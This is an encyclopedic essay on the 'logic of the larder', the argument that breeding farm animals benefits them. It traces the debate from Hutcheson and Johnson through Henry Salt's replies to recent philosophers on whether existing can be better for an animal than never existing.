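# The logic of the larder: whether being bred into existence benefits domesticated animals

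## What the argument claims and what it must prove

The logic of the larder is the argument in animal ethics that people who eat meat, eggs and dairy products do farm animals a favour, because those animals would never have existed if nobody had wanted the products. A larder is a room or cupboard for storing food, traditionally meat. The English vegetarian writer Henry Salt gave the argument its name while attacking it.

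Defenders of the larder argument answer the charge that farming is bad for animals by claiming that a world of vegetarians would be worse for them, since it would have hardly any pigs, cows or hens. Robison-Greene (2022) sets out the reasoning in *Meat Replacements and the Logic of the Larder*. The premises are that farm animals have, on average, lives worth living, that it is generally better to exist than not to, and that these animals would not exist if people did not raise them for food. The conclusion is that people benefit these animals by bringing them into existence for use as food. It would follow that plant-based and cell-cultured meat are bad for animals, because the animals they displace would never exist.

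Some defenders go further, such as the economist Robin Hanson, who concluded in 2002 that meat from animals with worthwhile lives is moral and "veggies are immoral" (quoted in John and Sebo 2020, *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*). He reasoned that buying the meat, unlike buying asparagus, causes more such animals to exist.

### The four premises

The argument needs four separate claims, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others.

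1. Existence can be good for the animal that has it, or at least the animal's existence makes the world better.
2. Demand for animal products adds animals.
3. The lives of those animals are worth living.
4. Having given an animal its life permits the treatment for which the life was given.

The "or" in premise 1 joins two different claims. In *The Diner's Defence*, a philosophical paper on eating meat, Podgorski distinguishes an impersonal version of the argument, on which farming is justified because the animals make the world better, from an "animal-affecting" version, on which it is justified because existing is good for the animals themselves. One version can hold without the other, and much of the confusion around the larder argument comes from switching between them partway through.

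Premise 2 is a claim about markets and breeding, and it limits the argument's reach. The philosopher Nicolas Delon (2016) points out in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* that the reasoning covers only animals that would not otherwise exist, which leaves out wild-caught fish and game that breeds on its own. Premise 3 combines facts about farms with a judgement about what makes a life go well.

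Premise 4 is a moral claim that defenders often leave unstated. Robison-Greene's version omits it. Her steps end with a good deed, and nothing in them supports the words "for use as food". Podgorski, following the philosopher Ben Bramble, explains that defenders need this premise because farming consists of bringing animals into existence and then treating them in a particular way, and justifying the first act does not by itself justify the second. The treatment usually includes killing, even in egg and dairy farming, because, as Delon notes, those industries have no use for male chicks, male calves and worn-out females.

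### Welfare totals and two kinds of benefit

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasure, satisfied preferences, or a list of goods that count whether or not the animal wants them. The larder argument works with any of these accounts, so we can discuss welfare in terms of good and bad experiences. The welfare total of a life is the good in it minus the bad. A life is worth living if its total is above zero.

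"Worth living" is a low standard that does not require a decent or humane life. Podgorski stresses that morally horrific practices may still produce lives that are worth living on balance. An animal with 10 units of good and 9 of bad in its life meets this standard. If the bad outweighs the good, premise 3 fails, and a defender who counts existence as a benefit to animals with good lives must also count it as a harm to those with bad ones.

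The word "benefit" needs the same care. If a vet treats a pig's infected foot, the pig is better off than the same pig would have been without the treatment. This is a comparative benefit, and most everyday benefits are comparative.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, argues that "better for" and "worse for" always compare two conditions of one individual, and that never existing is not a condition of anyone. On this view, existing cannot be better for a pig than never existing. The same reasoning has the odd result that even a life of unrelieved agony is not *worse* for an animal than never existing. Such a life is still bad for the animal, because "good" and "bad" do not require a comparison. A life with more good than bad in it can therefore be good for the animal without being better for it than some alternative. If McMahan is right, this non-comparative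 benefit is the only kind that a breeder could confer by breeding.

### One pig, two comparisons

Suppose a farmed pig's life up to slaughter contains 10 units of good, from food, warmth, sleep and the company of other pigs, and 4 units of bad, from crowding, boredom, rough handling and the journey to the slaughterhouse. Its welfare total is +6, so it has a life worth living. If the same pig were kept well to old age, its total would be +20. Nobody can measure such units in a real pig, but the numbers help make the comparisons clear.

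The first comparison sets the +6 against never existing. A pig that never exists has no welfare total, not even 0, because a total of 0 belongs to an animal that exists and whose good and bad cancel out. The absent pig counts as 0 only in a tally of all the welfare in the world, to which it contributes nothing. So the +6 can count as a benefit to the pig only in the non-comparative sense.

The second comparison is between +6 and +20. The same pig exists in both cases, so it is worse off in the ordinary comparative sense, by 14. Part of that difference comes from the years the pig would have lived after slaughter age. The rest comes from the benefits that better keeping would have added, or the harms it would have prevented, before then.

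The larder argument depends only on the first comparison. It holds as long as the pig's actual life totals more than zero, so cutting that total from +6 to +1 doesn't defeat it, and raising the value of the pig's possible old age from +20 to +60 doesn't weaken it. A farmer can't use the argument to decide how to treat a pig, because it supports the kindest farm and one where the pig's life is barely above zero equally well.

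The two comparisons are compatible. It can be good for the pig that it lived and bad for it that the farmer killed it at six months. McMahan grants that the practice of humane farming as a whole is good for the animals it creates, but he also holds that killing them, even painlessly, is worse for them than letting them live on.

A defender can reply that the +20 was never available, because farmers do not keep pigs into old age and would not have bred this one without meat to sell. This seems a fair description of the choice before breeding. Once the pig is born, however, the choice is whether to feed or kill it, and whether to house it well or badly. Philosophers judge a treatment against an alternative they call the baseline. The baseline before breeding is no pig, but at slaughter it is this pig, alive next year. McMahan thinks that the earlier act of creating the animal is irrelevant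 by then. A defender needs premise 4 to justify still using the first baseline at slaughter.

### Three conclusions

The logic of the larder has three conclusions, which need different premises. In *The Philosopher and the Pig*, an early reply to the argument, Salt (1896) observed that his opponents were asserting both that flesh-eating is morally justified and that the animals benefit from it. The third conclusion is about the world as a whole. Delon includes it in his summary of the argument, writing that humane farming, on this view, "benefits animals, consumers, and the world".

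The most modest conclusion is that the animal benefits. It requires premise 1 in its animal-affecting form and premise 3. Crediting people who eat meat, and not just the farmer who bred the animal, also requires premise 2, because their demand must have led to the animal's birth. Even then, buying pork today cannot benefit the pig it came from, which is already dead. If the purchase benefits any pig, it is one that a farmer will later breed because the pork sold.

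The second conclusion, that the world is better, requires the impersonal form of premise 1, plus premises 2 and 3. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Logic of the larder* presents this version, in which less demand means fewer farm animals and therefore less net welfare. Someone can accept this argument while denying that existence benefits the pig. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, so six extra units improve it by the same amount whoever has them.

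Premise 2 is also harder to establish here. A defender need only trace one pig's existence to demand to show that the pig benefited, but showing that the world is better requires counting everything else that changed, including the effects on people and on any wild animals that would have lived on the same land. The replaceability claim, that creating another animal with an equally good life makes up for the loss in killing one, is also about how good the world is overall. It doesn't help the animal-affecting form of the larder argument. If the farmer kills our pig and replaces it with a second pig whose life is also worth +6, the first pig gains nothing.

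John and Sebo distinguish a weak and a strong version of this conclusion. On the weak version, eating some farm animals is permissible, and the defender has to show only that adding animals with positive welfare does not make the world worse, other things being equal. On the strong version, eating them is required because adding them makes the world better. A defender can easily argue for the weak version but claim the strong one. Yannic Kappes, in a manuscript listed on PhilArchive, criticizes Zangwill's essays for a duty to eat meat on similar grounds, objecting that Zangwill officially argues for a rather weak thesis but makes practical recommendations that rest on a much stronger one.

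Most people who make the argument want to conclude that the animal's user is entitled to treat it as planned, but premises 1 to 3 do not establish this. The vet who saved the pig's foot also left the pig better off than it would have been, and nobody infers that she may now do what she likes with it. The argument therefore needs premise 4, which claims that when the benefit is creation, it does give the user permission. The language of debt can hide this gap. Describing the argument in The New York Review of Books, Peter Singer wrote that on this view the animals "owe all the pleasures of their existence to meat-eaters". To owe something to a person can mean merely to have it because of what that person did, or it can mean to be in that person's debt. Premises 1 to 3 support at most the first sense.

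The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare argued for permission without premise 4. As Delon reports his case, an act that does no harm overall does no wrong, and a happy life, even a short one, is better for an animal than no life. But Hare held that a course of action involving some harm is blameless only if it brings greater benefits and "there is no alternative with a greater balance of good over harm". That condition makes the +20 relevant again. Hare's defender has to show that no available way of using the farm, the feed and the money would do more good, which is far harder than showing that one pig's total is above zero. Hare's reasoning also makes raising and killing animals a duty wherever that would do the most good.

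### The animal and the breed

People often mix these claims with another, that farming is good for pigs or chickens *as a kind*. The food writer Michael Pollan, whom Delon quotes, says that chickens' well-being depends on the people who eat them, but adds, "Not the individual chicken, perhaps, but Chicken – the species." Other writers describe domestication as a bargain in which animals trade their lives for food, shelter and reproductive success.

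The larder argument is about individual animals, and a breed's success is no evidence that they benefit. A breed can number in the millions while every pig in it has a welfare total of −6. A breed can also survive without demand for its meat, in a few small herds, perhaps in sanctuaries, long after people have stopped eating it. Someone might still hold that breeds have a value of their own, apart from the welfare of their members. McMahan doubts it. In a passage reprinted by the technology-ethics institute IEET, he sees no reason to think that donkeys as a group have a special value that mules lack, merely because donkeys can produce fertile offspring and mules cannot. A defender who disagrees has a case for conservation, which a modest herd would satisfy. That case is separate from the claim about the pig's +6, because only individual animals eat, sleep and feel pain, and so only they have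 welfare totals.

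## The exchange between Salt and the philosophers

Samuel Johnson, the English critic and dictionary-maker, made the larder argument in 1776, but treated the individual animal and the breed as one. The Reading Experience Database, an Open University record of what people in Britain read, dates his remark to no later than 31 May of that year. He said that people talk a great deal about the misery they cause to animals, but that the animals "are recompensed by existence". If they were not useful, he added, nobody would protect them, and they "would not be nearly so numerous". Only the first claim concerns what an animal gets in return for its suffering. The second is about how many animals exist, and a larger herd does not compensate any individual cow in it.

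James Boswell, Johnson's biographer, recorded the remark but was not satisfied with it. He thought the question was whether animals that suffer for human service and entertainment "would accept of existence upon the terms on which they have it". He added that Madame de Sévigné, a French letter-writer who had enjoyed a good deal in life, still complained that she had never consented to exist. Another of Johnson's sayings that Boswell collected that spring could pass for an answer: every man must "take existence on the terms on which it is given to him". Johnson was talking about men who cannot safely drink wine. His advice would suit cattle, which have no say in the terms of their existence, but it does not justify the farmer who sets those terms.

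Boswell traced the argument to Francis Hutcheson, the Scottish philosopher who taught Adam Smith. He cited only "Moral Philosophy", which could mean either Hutcheson's *Short Introduction to Moral Philosophy* or his longer *System of Moral Philosophy*. The economist Daniel Klein reprints the relevant passage of the *Short Introduction*, from the 1747 English text, in Econlib's *Francis Hutcheson Speaks to Veganism*. Hutcheson reasoned that tame animals would die of hunger, cold or predators without human care, and that people could not sustain this care without some return. He concluded that the two form a natural community, in which people govern and the animals provide labour, milk or wool in return for their care. He defended eating them on the condition that a growing population would otherwise starve. He then added that without such use "far fewer of these animals" would "come into life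 or be preserved in it".

Most of this concerns animals that already exist. A sheep that a shepherd saves from a wolf is better off than it would otherwise have been. This is an ordinary comparative benefit, and the sheep can give wool in return. Johnson kept only the clause about coming into life, and he also left out Hutcheson's limits. Hutcheson called useless cruelty to animals "highly blameable", and he held that the interest of the whole animal system favours multiplying human beings even if that means fewer animals. The encyclopedia article *A System of Moral Philosophy, in Three Books* reports that Aaron Garrett finds an early argument for animal rights in the *System*, because Hutcheson based moral concern on the capacity to suffer.

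### Pigeons in Parliament

A century later, Sir Herbert Maxwell, a Scottish member of Parliament, applied the argument to pigeons. On 7 March 1883 the House of Commons debated a bill to ban the shooting of captive birds as they flew out of traps. Its sponsor, a Glasgow member named Anderson, described trappers who pulled out a pigeon's tail to make it fly, or put out one of its eyes to control its direction. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, Maxwell replied that he did not defend pigeon-shooting as such but feared for other field sports.

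Maxwell asked Anderson to consider the bill from the pigeons' standpoint. Breeders raised the birds, called blue-rocks, only because sportsmen paid for them, so a ban would stop them from ever existing. He asked whether Anderson, if he were a blue-rock, would rather accept a short and happy life with a violent end or reject life altogether "upon such terms". Boswell had asked the same question, but Maxwell expected the opposite answer. Maxwell thought the existing law was more merciful to the birds. He added that foxes would have disappeared from the country long ago if people had not hunted them.

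W. E. Forster, who supported the bill, replied that Anderson would find the exercise difficult, because he had to imagine himself "not a blue-rock in existence, but a blue-rock before it was born". Salt loved this reply and quoted it at least twice, but he reversed it, so that the proper concern became "not a blue rock before existence, but a blue rock in existence". In Hansard, Forster is teasing Maxwell for asking a man to imagine being a bird that did not yet exist, while in Salt's version he is making a moral claim, that our duties are to the bird in the trap. Neither wording is certain, because Hansard then reported speeches in the third person.

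The bill passed its second reading by 195 votes to 40, according to The Spectator, after Anderson gave up a clause protecting wild animals in captivity. The House of Lords rejected it, as Salt recorded in *Cruel Sports*.

### The pig's interest in bacon

By 1886 Salt had met the argument often enough as a defence of eating meat to publish a reply, and in the 1890s it appeared in two books of moral philosophy. In *Natural Rights* (1895), D. G. Ritchie wrote that "it has been well said" that a wholly Jewish world would have no pigs, and asked whether a vegetarian world would have any sheep or cattle "well cared for, and guarded against starvation". His wording suggests that the line about pigs was already in circulation. Leslie Stephen also used the line in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896), where he judged no argument for vegetarianism "so weak as the argument from humanity". The reason he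 gave, "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", became the most quoted sentence in the dispute.

Leslie Stephen claimed that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon. A living pig has an interest in food, warmth and staying alive. Continuing demand for bacon pays for its feed, but also means it will be slaughtered within the year. That leaves pigs not yet bred as the ones whose interest he could have meant.

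The surgeon Sir Henry Thompson developed the idea at length in the *Nineteenth Century*, a monthly review, in April 1898. Salt quoted him extensively in his reply, the pamphlet *The Sanctity of Life* (1898). Thompson wanted to relieve the "kind hearts" of people troubled by slaughter. A person who eats animals, he wrote, is "promoting life by propagating them for the purpose of food". He argued that breeding "confers life on millions of beings possessing considerable capacity for enjoyment", who live in far more comfort and safety than wild animals. He said that farm animals die without foreseeing it, almost instantly and without pain, but added "Or it should be so", which makes this an account of how slaughter ought to be, not necessarily how it was. Thompson thus made a claim about how well the animals live, which Stephen's joke had left out.

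W. R. Inge, the Dean of St Paul's Cathedral in London, revived Stephen's sentence in the second series of his *Outspoken Essays*. Salt reprinted the passage in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923). Inge accepted that Darwin had shown animals to be our distant cousins, with "as good a right on this planet as we have". But he argued that everything in nature eats and is eaten, and that "if we assume that survival has a value for the brutes", nobody has a greater interest in the demand for pork than the pig. He did think killing for pleasure barbarous. "Survival" is an odd word to use here, because a pig that values survival has a reason to object to being slaughtered. Salt asked how animals could have a right to the planet and still owe us their lives for bringing them to it.

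### Salt on the non-existent

Salt answered the argument repeatedly over 46 years. Its name comes from the title of one of his pieces, "Logic of the Larder", in *The Humanities of Diet* (Salt, 1914). He made four replies of unequal quality, which he often mixed together.

In *A Plea for Vegetarianism* (1886), Salt began with a simpler worry, that unwanted livestock would overrun a vegetarian country or starve in it. He replied that breeders supply animals "precisely in proportion" to demand, so fewer customers would mean fewer animals. In saying this, he conceded that demand adds animals, so a more "metaphysical" meat-eater, as Salt called him, can object that fewer animals would mean less animal happiness.

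Salt answered with a dilemma. Either an animal exists in some form before its life begins or it doesn't. If it does, that earlier state may be happier than life, for all anyone knows, so a breeder cannot claim to have done the animal a kindness. If it doesn't, which Salt thought more probable, it has no qualities at all, so it can't feel pleasure or pain, and "better" and "worse" don't apply to it. Salt wrote, "Of the non-existent we can predicate just this—nothing." He added that if giving life to our existing flocks is a kindness to them, failing to breed more must be unkind to the unborn ones.

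Salt was fond of that last point and used it for comedy. In one of his short poems, "the Pigs Unborn, the Pigs Forsaken" reproach vegetarians for robbing them of their birthright, which is to live in muck and die by the knife. In his one-act play *The Dilemma of the Dean* (1932), a deputation of these pigs visits Dean Inge in his study. Their leader asks how Inge knows that they wish to exist, and whether they might be content to remain as they are. "As you are?" Inge replies. "But, my friend, you are not." The leader then asks how, in that case, they could have had an "interest" in bacon, and Inge declines to go into such abstruse problems.

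The joke works against Stephen and Inge because both spoke of an interest, and an interest has to belong to somebody. It also works against anyone who thinks vegetarians wrong the pigs they leave unborn. But a defender can restate the argument without mentioning unborn pigs. He can say that an existing pig has a life that is good for it, which is the non-comparative benefit McMahan allows, or he can adopt the total view and say that the world contains more welfare with the pig in it. Philosophers still dispute whether existing can be better for someone than never existing, but Salt's opponents could have avoided that dispute with more careful wording.

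Salt seems to have broken his own rule too. In 1898 he objected that land under grain and fruit supports many more people than land under cattle, so Thompson's policy would be "lessening human life that there might be more beef and mutton". Hutcheson had similarly ranked human numbers above animal numbers. If nothing can be said of those who never exist, it is hard to see why the missing people should count as a loss. Perhaps Salt was only showing where Thompson's own reasoning led. If he meant the objection seriously, he was treating additional lives as valuable, as he had forbidden Thompson to do.

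### What Salt conceded

Salt granted that someone already alive may be glad to have lived. He told his readers to "heartily accept" what Thompson wrote about the joyfulness of life. In 1923 he quoted the Roman poet Lucretius, who held that whoever has been born must want to go on living for as long as life gives him pleasure, but that never being born harms no one.

This concedes more than Salt seems to have noticed. If a man is glad to have lived, and is not deceiving himself, his life has been good for him. A pig probably cannot look back and feel glad to have lived, but its experiences can still be more good than bad. Salt's remarks about non-existence therefore leave him unable to deny that a well-kept pig's life is good for it. To reject even the modest conclusion that the animal benefits, he has to argue about the facts.

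Salt called the farmed pig filthy and degraded, asked whether force-fed geese should be grateful, and insisted that slaughter was slow and painful and that long journeys by ship and rail made it worse. He cited two naturalists, W. H. Hudson and Alfred Russel Wallace, against Thompson's low opinion of life in the wild. Wallace described wild animals as having "full and happy lives" that usually end in a quick death. Salt offered no counts or measurements to support this generalization. His evidence about farming came from Victorian farms and slaughterhouses, so it can't settle whether being bred benefits animals on other kinds of farm.

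However, the concession doesn't help justify the killing. Lucretius's point was that the living want to go on living. If a pig's life is good, that is a reason to let the pig keep living, and Salt asked Thompson why, if life is such a blessing, it should be a kindness to take it away. Thompson could answer that the animal would never have lived without the plan to kill it. But that answer assumes that giving an animal life permits using it as planned, and the animal's being glad to be alive doesn't show that this is true.

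### The bargain

Boswell and Maxwell both asked what terms an animal would accept. Thompson wrote that people almost universally accept life as a precious heritage, and Salt thought Thompson had begged the question by using the word "accept". "There can be no 'acceptance' without free option", Salt wrote, and a creature whose consciousness begins with its life never had an option, so it could only acquiesce. The pig in *The Philosopher and the Pig* tells Stephen that nobody consulted its wishes about entering the world, "nor did I purchase life on condition of my own butchery".

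Salt is right that no pig has agreed to anything, but a defender of the larder argument may not need an agreement. Parents do not ask their children's permission to have them, and a vet does not ask a pig before treating its foot, yet the child and the pig can still benefit. Without consent, the animal hasn't waived any objection to being killed, but this doesn't show that its life was bad for it.

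Defenders can also ask, as Maxwell did, what an animal *would* accept if it understood the offer. Salt would reply that before birth there is nobody to make the offer to. If we set that objection aside, we can imagine a creature with a pig's likes and dislikes choosing between six months of decent life and nothing. It might well accept the six months, but it would also accept five months, or one, or six with a daily beating, as long as the good in its life outweighed the bad. Its acceptance is very weak evidence that the terms are fair, because the breeder sets both options and the only alternative is nothing. Salt called the supposed bargain "a very shabby one" and asked whether eaters of veal and lamb should count as benefactors too, given the "rather short term" they allow. He had already seen that the breeder could set any terms, though later philosophers have built a fuller case against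 a giver's right to set them.

### What else the reasoning would excuse

Salt opened his 1886 reply with an objection about vivisection, before he discussed non-existence. A vivisector, someone who experiments on live animals, could breed rabbits for the purpose and argue that it is better for them "to live a year and be tortured an hour" than not to live at all. Salt told the humane meat-eater that this argument was "precisely identical" to his own.

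Suppose the rabbit's year contains 10 units of net good and the hour of torture 4 units of bad. The rabbit's life then totals +6, the same as the farmed pig's in the earlier example. The demand for experiments caused the rabbit to exist, just as the demand for pork caused the pig to exist. So if the farmer is entitled to slaughter the pig because its life totals +6 and the demand for pork caused it to exist, the vivisector is entitled to torture the rabbit for an hour on the same grounds. Anyone who thinks the torture is wrong has to either deny that the farmer is entitled to slaughter the pig or find a relevant difference between the cases.

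This objection does not depend on whether existence can be compared with non-existence. If existing could be better for a rabbit than never existing, Salt would lose his point about the non-existent, but the problem raised by the vivisection case would remain. Salt's own sequence shows this, because he wrote that the case "may lead us to suspect the validity of such reasoning" before he set out to find the mistake.

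Salt may have rejected the wrong premise. He wrote in 1923 that if we assume it is a benefit to bring an animal into the world, hardly any treatment is beyond justifying, and concluded that the assumption "is delusive". But when several premises together lead to an unacceptable conclusion, it follows only that at least one of them is false. The false one could be the premise that a past benefit permits harm now. This seems more likely, since we can believe that a year of life was good for a rabbit and still condemn an hour of cruelty to it.

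Salt also overstated how much the reasoning would excuse. In 1886 he said that it would justify "any torture whatever", and in 1898 that "there is no treatment that cannot be justified" by the supposed contract. But a defender of the argument who requires that the animal's life be worth living can reject any treatment bad enough to make that life worse than none. This rules out how animals are treated in the worst laboratories and probably on the worst farms. It still allows a great deal of cruelty to animals that otherwise live well, which is enough for Salt's purpose.

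Blood sports were the easy case, because Maxwell had already used the argument to defend them. Applying it to hunting was awkward for Inge, who condemned hunting but ate pork. In Salt's play, the leader of the unborn pigs asks why the fox doesn't have the same interest in the hunt as the pig has in bacon. The Dean answers that bacon is a necessity and hunting "merely a cruel amusement". If that is true, the difference is real, and many people would accept it. But the pig points out that the Dean had appealed to the pig's own interest. If necessity justifies eating the pig, the Dean should have argued from necessity instead of claiming that the pig benefits.

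Salt put the most emphasis on what the argument would justify doing to human beings. *The Sanctity of Life* extends it to slave-breeders, who could say that the people they owned would not otherwise have existed, and to parents, who could excuse any ill-treatment by saying that their children owe them their lives. It also extends the argument to cannibals who breed their victims, and Salt cited an old report of a people in Peru who fattened and ate the children of their captive women. He also imagined a future Sultan, more "philanthropic" than the one then massacring Armenians, who would breed them for slaughter. Thompson would have to praise this Sultan for adding to the sum of life.

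Thompson had tried to distinguish the human case in advance by saying that animals do not foresee their deaths, while people often dread theirs. Salt's reply was poor because it relied on the Egyptologist Flinders Petrie, who claimed that Chinese people and Africans were indifferent to dying, a prejudice presented as anthropology. Salt did not need Petrie, because the Peruvian story was about small children, who foresee their deaths no better than lambs do. If the absence of dread makes it acceptable to kill a creature bred for the purpose, it also makes it acceptable to kill those children. Few defenders will accept that, so their argument must depend on some other difference between people and animals.

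### The motive

Salt also objected to people's motives for making the argument. His pig tells Stephen that "the wish is father to the thought", meaning that Stephen decided to eat the pig first and then looked for a moral reason. In 1923 Salt illustrated the point with a story about an oddly dressed reformer whom the British Museum's reading room had turned away. The man asked whether the trouble was his missing hat, his long hair or his gown. The staff said no each time, until only his sandals were left to object to. Salt thought that meat-eaters similarly turned to the larder argument after running out of other excuses. In the 1932 play, the pigs conclude that the Dean is considerate to foxes because he doesn't hunt and inconsiderate to pigs because he eats them.

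This fails as a refutation, since people can have selfish reasons for believing something true. A farmer who cares only about bacon could still give a pig a good life. Motive does matter to Thompson's further claim that meat-eaters may "conscientiously feel pleasure" in their part in spreading life. We don't usually owe someone gratitude for a benefit he conferred by accident while pursuing his own interests. The suspicion is also a reasonable basis for checking whether defenders apply the argument consistently, and checking found an inconsistency in Inge's case.

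### Chesterton's club

The best contemporary answer to Salt's human cases came from the writer G. K. Chesterton, who reviewed the second edition of Salt's *The Logic of Vegetarianism* in the *Daily News* on 10 April 1906. The review, *The Logic of Cannibalism*, attacks the step Salt relied on whenever he argued from eating animals to eating people, though it doesn't discuss the larder argument by name.

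Chesterton wrote that Salt treated the difference between people and animals as one of degree, as if a cannibal were only somewhat crueller than a man who eats beef. Chesterton was willing to say that the pity we owe to suffering creatures differs only in degree. But he argued that people also owe one another something besides pity, because each belongs to a "fixed, responsible and reciprocal society", "a club to which we owe our subscription". He suggested asking a flea whether it belongs to this society. Breaking a cat's back is cruel, he wrote, but breaking a man's back also breaks "an implied treaty".

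He took this far enough to write that, if we judged human beings only by the animal side of their lives, it might be "a very kind thing" to breed them, keep them well, kill them painlessly and eat them. He knew that it would not be kind, because people have a sense of dignity and would take being eaten as an insult, whereas nobody can say what insults a pig. He also warned that anyone who blurs the line between people and animals may end up giving people only the kindness we show to animals, when they want citizenship and equality.

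Chesterton's reply has force against the slave-breeder and the cannibal, since it explains why a person's good life does not entitle anyone to own or eat him. It gives no reason to object to vivisecting rabbits or hunting foxes, which are outside human society along with the pig. Chesterton admitted that the existence of a human society "does not prove that eating animals is allowable". His test of membership is also weak. A newborn baby could no more answer his question about treaties than the flea could, and slave-owners had long told themselves that the people they bred were outside the society of those with rights. He could say that every human being belongs by birth, but membership would then no longer depend on reciprocity.

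Chesterton's club also fits badly with the argument that Salt was fighting. If pigs may be eaten because they are outside human society, the gift of life is irrelevant, and a wild boar that owes nothing to any farmer may be eaten on the same grounds. Hutcheson had placed tame animals inside a community with people, as subjects who shared a common interest with their rulers and gave something in return for their protection. Chesterton put them outside every treaty, which removes both the agreement that might have protected the pig and any agreement under which it could owe the farmer its life.

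## Whether existence can be good for the one who exists

Some of Salt's opponents spoke of the interests of unborn pigs, which broke his rule that we can say nothing about the non-existent. A defender of the larder argument could follow the rule by claiming only that a living pig is better off for having come into existence. The philosopher John Broome argued against that kind of claim in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999). He wrote about people, but his reasoning applies equally to the farmed pig whose life has a welfare total of +6.

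1. Suppose it is better for the pig to live this life than never to have lived at all.
2. Then if the pig had never lived, that would have been worse for it.
3. But if the pig had never lived, there would have been no pig for anything to be worse for.
4. So step 2 is false, and the supposition in step 1 is false too.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) point out in *The Value of Existence* that the same argument, with "better" and "worse" swapped, applies to a hen whose life totals −6.

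Step 3 is hard to deny. It relies on what philosophers call actualism, the assumption that an individual has properties and stands in relations only in situations where it exists. "Better for" seems to be such a relation, because exercise can be better for you than binge drinking only if you exist.

The move from step 1 to step 2 is easier to question. Krister Bykvist (2007), in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, made it explicit by splitting it into two principles, which he calls Converse and Accessibility. According to Converse, if one thing is better for you than another, the second is worse for you than the first. According to Accessibility, if something is better or worse for you than an alternative, this would still be true if the thing actually happened. Suppose existing is better for the pig than not existing. Converse implies that not existing is worse for the pig. Accessibility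 then implies that not existing would still be worse for the pig if it did not exist, which is impossible.

Anyone who wants to say that existing is better for the pig has to give up one of these principles or explain how a pig that never exists could have welfare. Jesper Ryberg gave up Converse, holding that existence is better for a happy animal than non-existence, but that non-existence is not worse for it than existence. Bykvist thinks this is as desperate as denying that if one person is taller than another, the second is shorter than the first, and it's hard to disagree.

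### Counting the absent pig as zero

Melinda Roberts assigns a welfare level to individuals who don't exist. Her example is Nora, whose life is worse than no life. If Nora didn't exist, she would have no properties, and Roberts reasons that the welfare in this empty set of properties adds up to zero. Since Nora's actual welfare is below zero, it would have been better for her never to exist. By the same arithmetic, our pig gains 6 by existing.

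Nils Holtug gives a different argument for assigning zero value to non-existence. If an animal exists but nothing good or bad ever happens to it, its life has zero value for it. Nothing good or bad happens to an animal that never exists either, so its non-existence also has zero value for it. Broome objects that having no value is different from having zero value. Logic has no temperature, for example, but that doesn't make it zero degrees and colder than the ocean. Holtug replies that a temperature of zero requires certain properties to be present, whereas zero value only requires certain properties to be absent.

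Bykvist sides with Broome but thinks the main problem is instead that Holtug's first case includes an animal for whom its life is neutral and the second doesn't. The phrase "an animal that never exists" hides this difference because it seems to describe some animal.

A defender of Holtug could say that "neutral for the pig" means only that nothing is good or bad for the pig, which is true when there is no pig. Bykvist shows that this has strange results. The number 6 would be neutral for you, since it can't be good or bad for you. If a hen suffers in a world where our pig never existed, her suffering is bad for her and neutral for the pig, so her suffering would be better for the pig than for her. An egalitarian who wanted everyone equally well off would have to reduce every living creature's welfare to zero, to match all those who never exist.

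If we give such zeros no moral weight, then, as Bykvist says, we can't use them to show that creating someone makes things better for them in a way that matters morally. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz add that Roberts seems to contradict herself, because she gives Nora a welfare level in a situation where she also says that Nora has no properties.

A bolder version, which Ingmar Persson takes in his book *Inclusive Ethics*, accepts that absent individuals are there in some sense. According to Bykvist and Campbell's *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, he holds that those who never exist are merely possible beings, and that non-existence is worse for them than existence with a good life. This would make step 3 false. It would also mean that the unborn pigs in Salt's play have a genuine grievance after all, and they would have it against pig farmers too, since no farmer breeds more than a tiny fraction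 of the pigs he could. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt that such beings have more than merely possible welfare, and a merely possible loss seems a poor reason to breed an actual pig.

### Better for the pig, because the pig exists

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept Converse and agree that pigs that never exist have no welfare. But they reject Accessibility, which lets them still think that existing can be better for a pig than not existing.

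Their argument depends on what has to exist for the relation "better for" to hold. The relation connects the state of the pig's having this life, the state of its never existing, and the pig. States, they say, are abstract, like possible arrangements of a room, so both can exist even though only one is realised. The pig is a concrete animal and exists only if it lives. While it lives, all three exist, and the first state can be better for the pig than the second. If it is, the second state *is* worse for the pig. But if the pig had never lived, the relation wouldn't have held, because there would have been no pig. So we can accept step 1 and deny step 2.

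This seems less odd for preferences. A woman may prefer her life to never having been born, although she would have had no preference otherwise. Bykvist accepts this for preferences but denies that it holds for welfare. In his view, a comparative benefit has to be a gain over what you would otherwise have had, and a pig that never existed would have had no level of welfare, not even zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that Accessibility appeals to us only because the same individual usually exists in both of the outcomes we compare.

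Bykvist also argues that giving up Accessibility causes trouble if we use "worse for" to decide what is wrong. Suppose an act is wrong if it is worse for someone and better for nobody, and not wrong if it is worse for nobody. A farmer can hatch a hen who will live in misery. If he hatches her, her existence is worse for her than non-existence, so he acts wrongly. If he doesn't hatch her, there is no hen for whom existence is worse, so hatching her wouldn't have been wrong. The farmer would have to know whether he was going to hatch her before he could know whether it was wrong. If he had to hatch one of two such hens, he would act wrongly whichever he chose, although hatching the other wouldn't have been wrong.

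Bykvist acknowledges that we can avoid this problem by looking at how much good and bad each option contains, since those amounts don't change with what the farmer does. But then the moral theory uses only facts about what is good or bad for animals, and it no longer needs the claim that existing is *better* for them.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain what this claim adds by imagining a guardian angel who cares about only one individual. One outcome is better for that individual than another if the guardian would prefer it for the individual's sake. The guardian prefers that a creature exist if its life would contain more good than bad, and that it not exist if its life would contain more bad than good. She can have these preferences without assigning any welfare to the creature in the outcome where it doesn't exist.

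The guardian is especially useful in the case of farm animals. In a simpler version of the idea, which Broome credits to Rabinowicz, one history is better for you than another if you prefer it. A pig presumably has no preference between existing and never having existed, so this test wouldn't apply to it, but the guardian can have the preference on its behalf.

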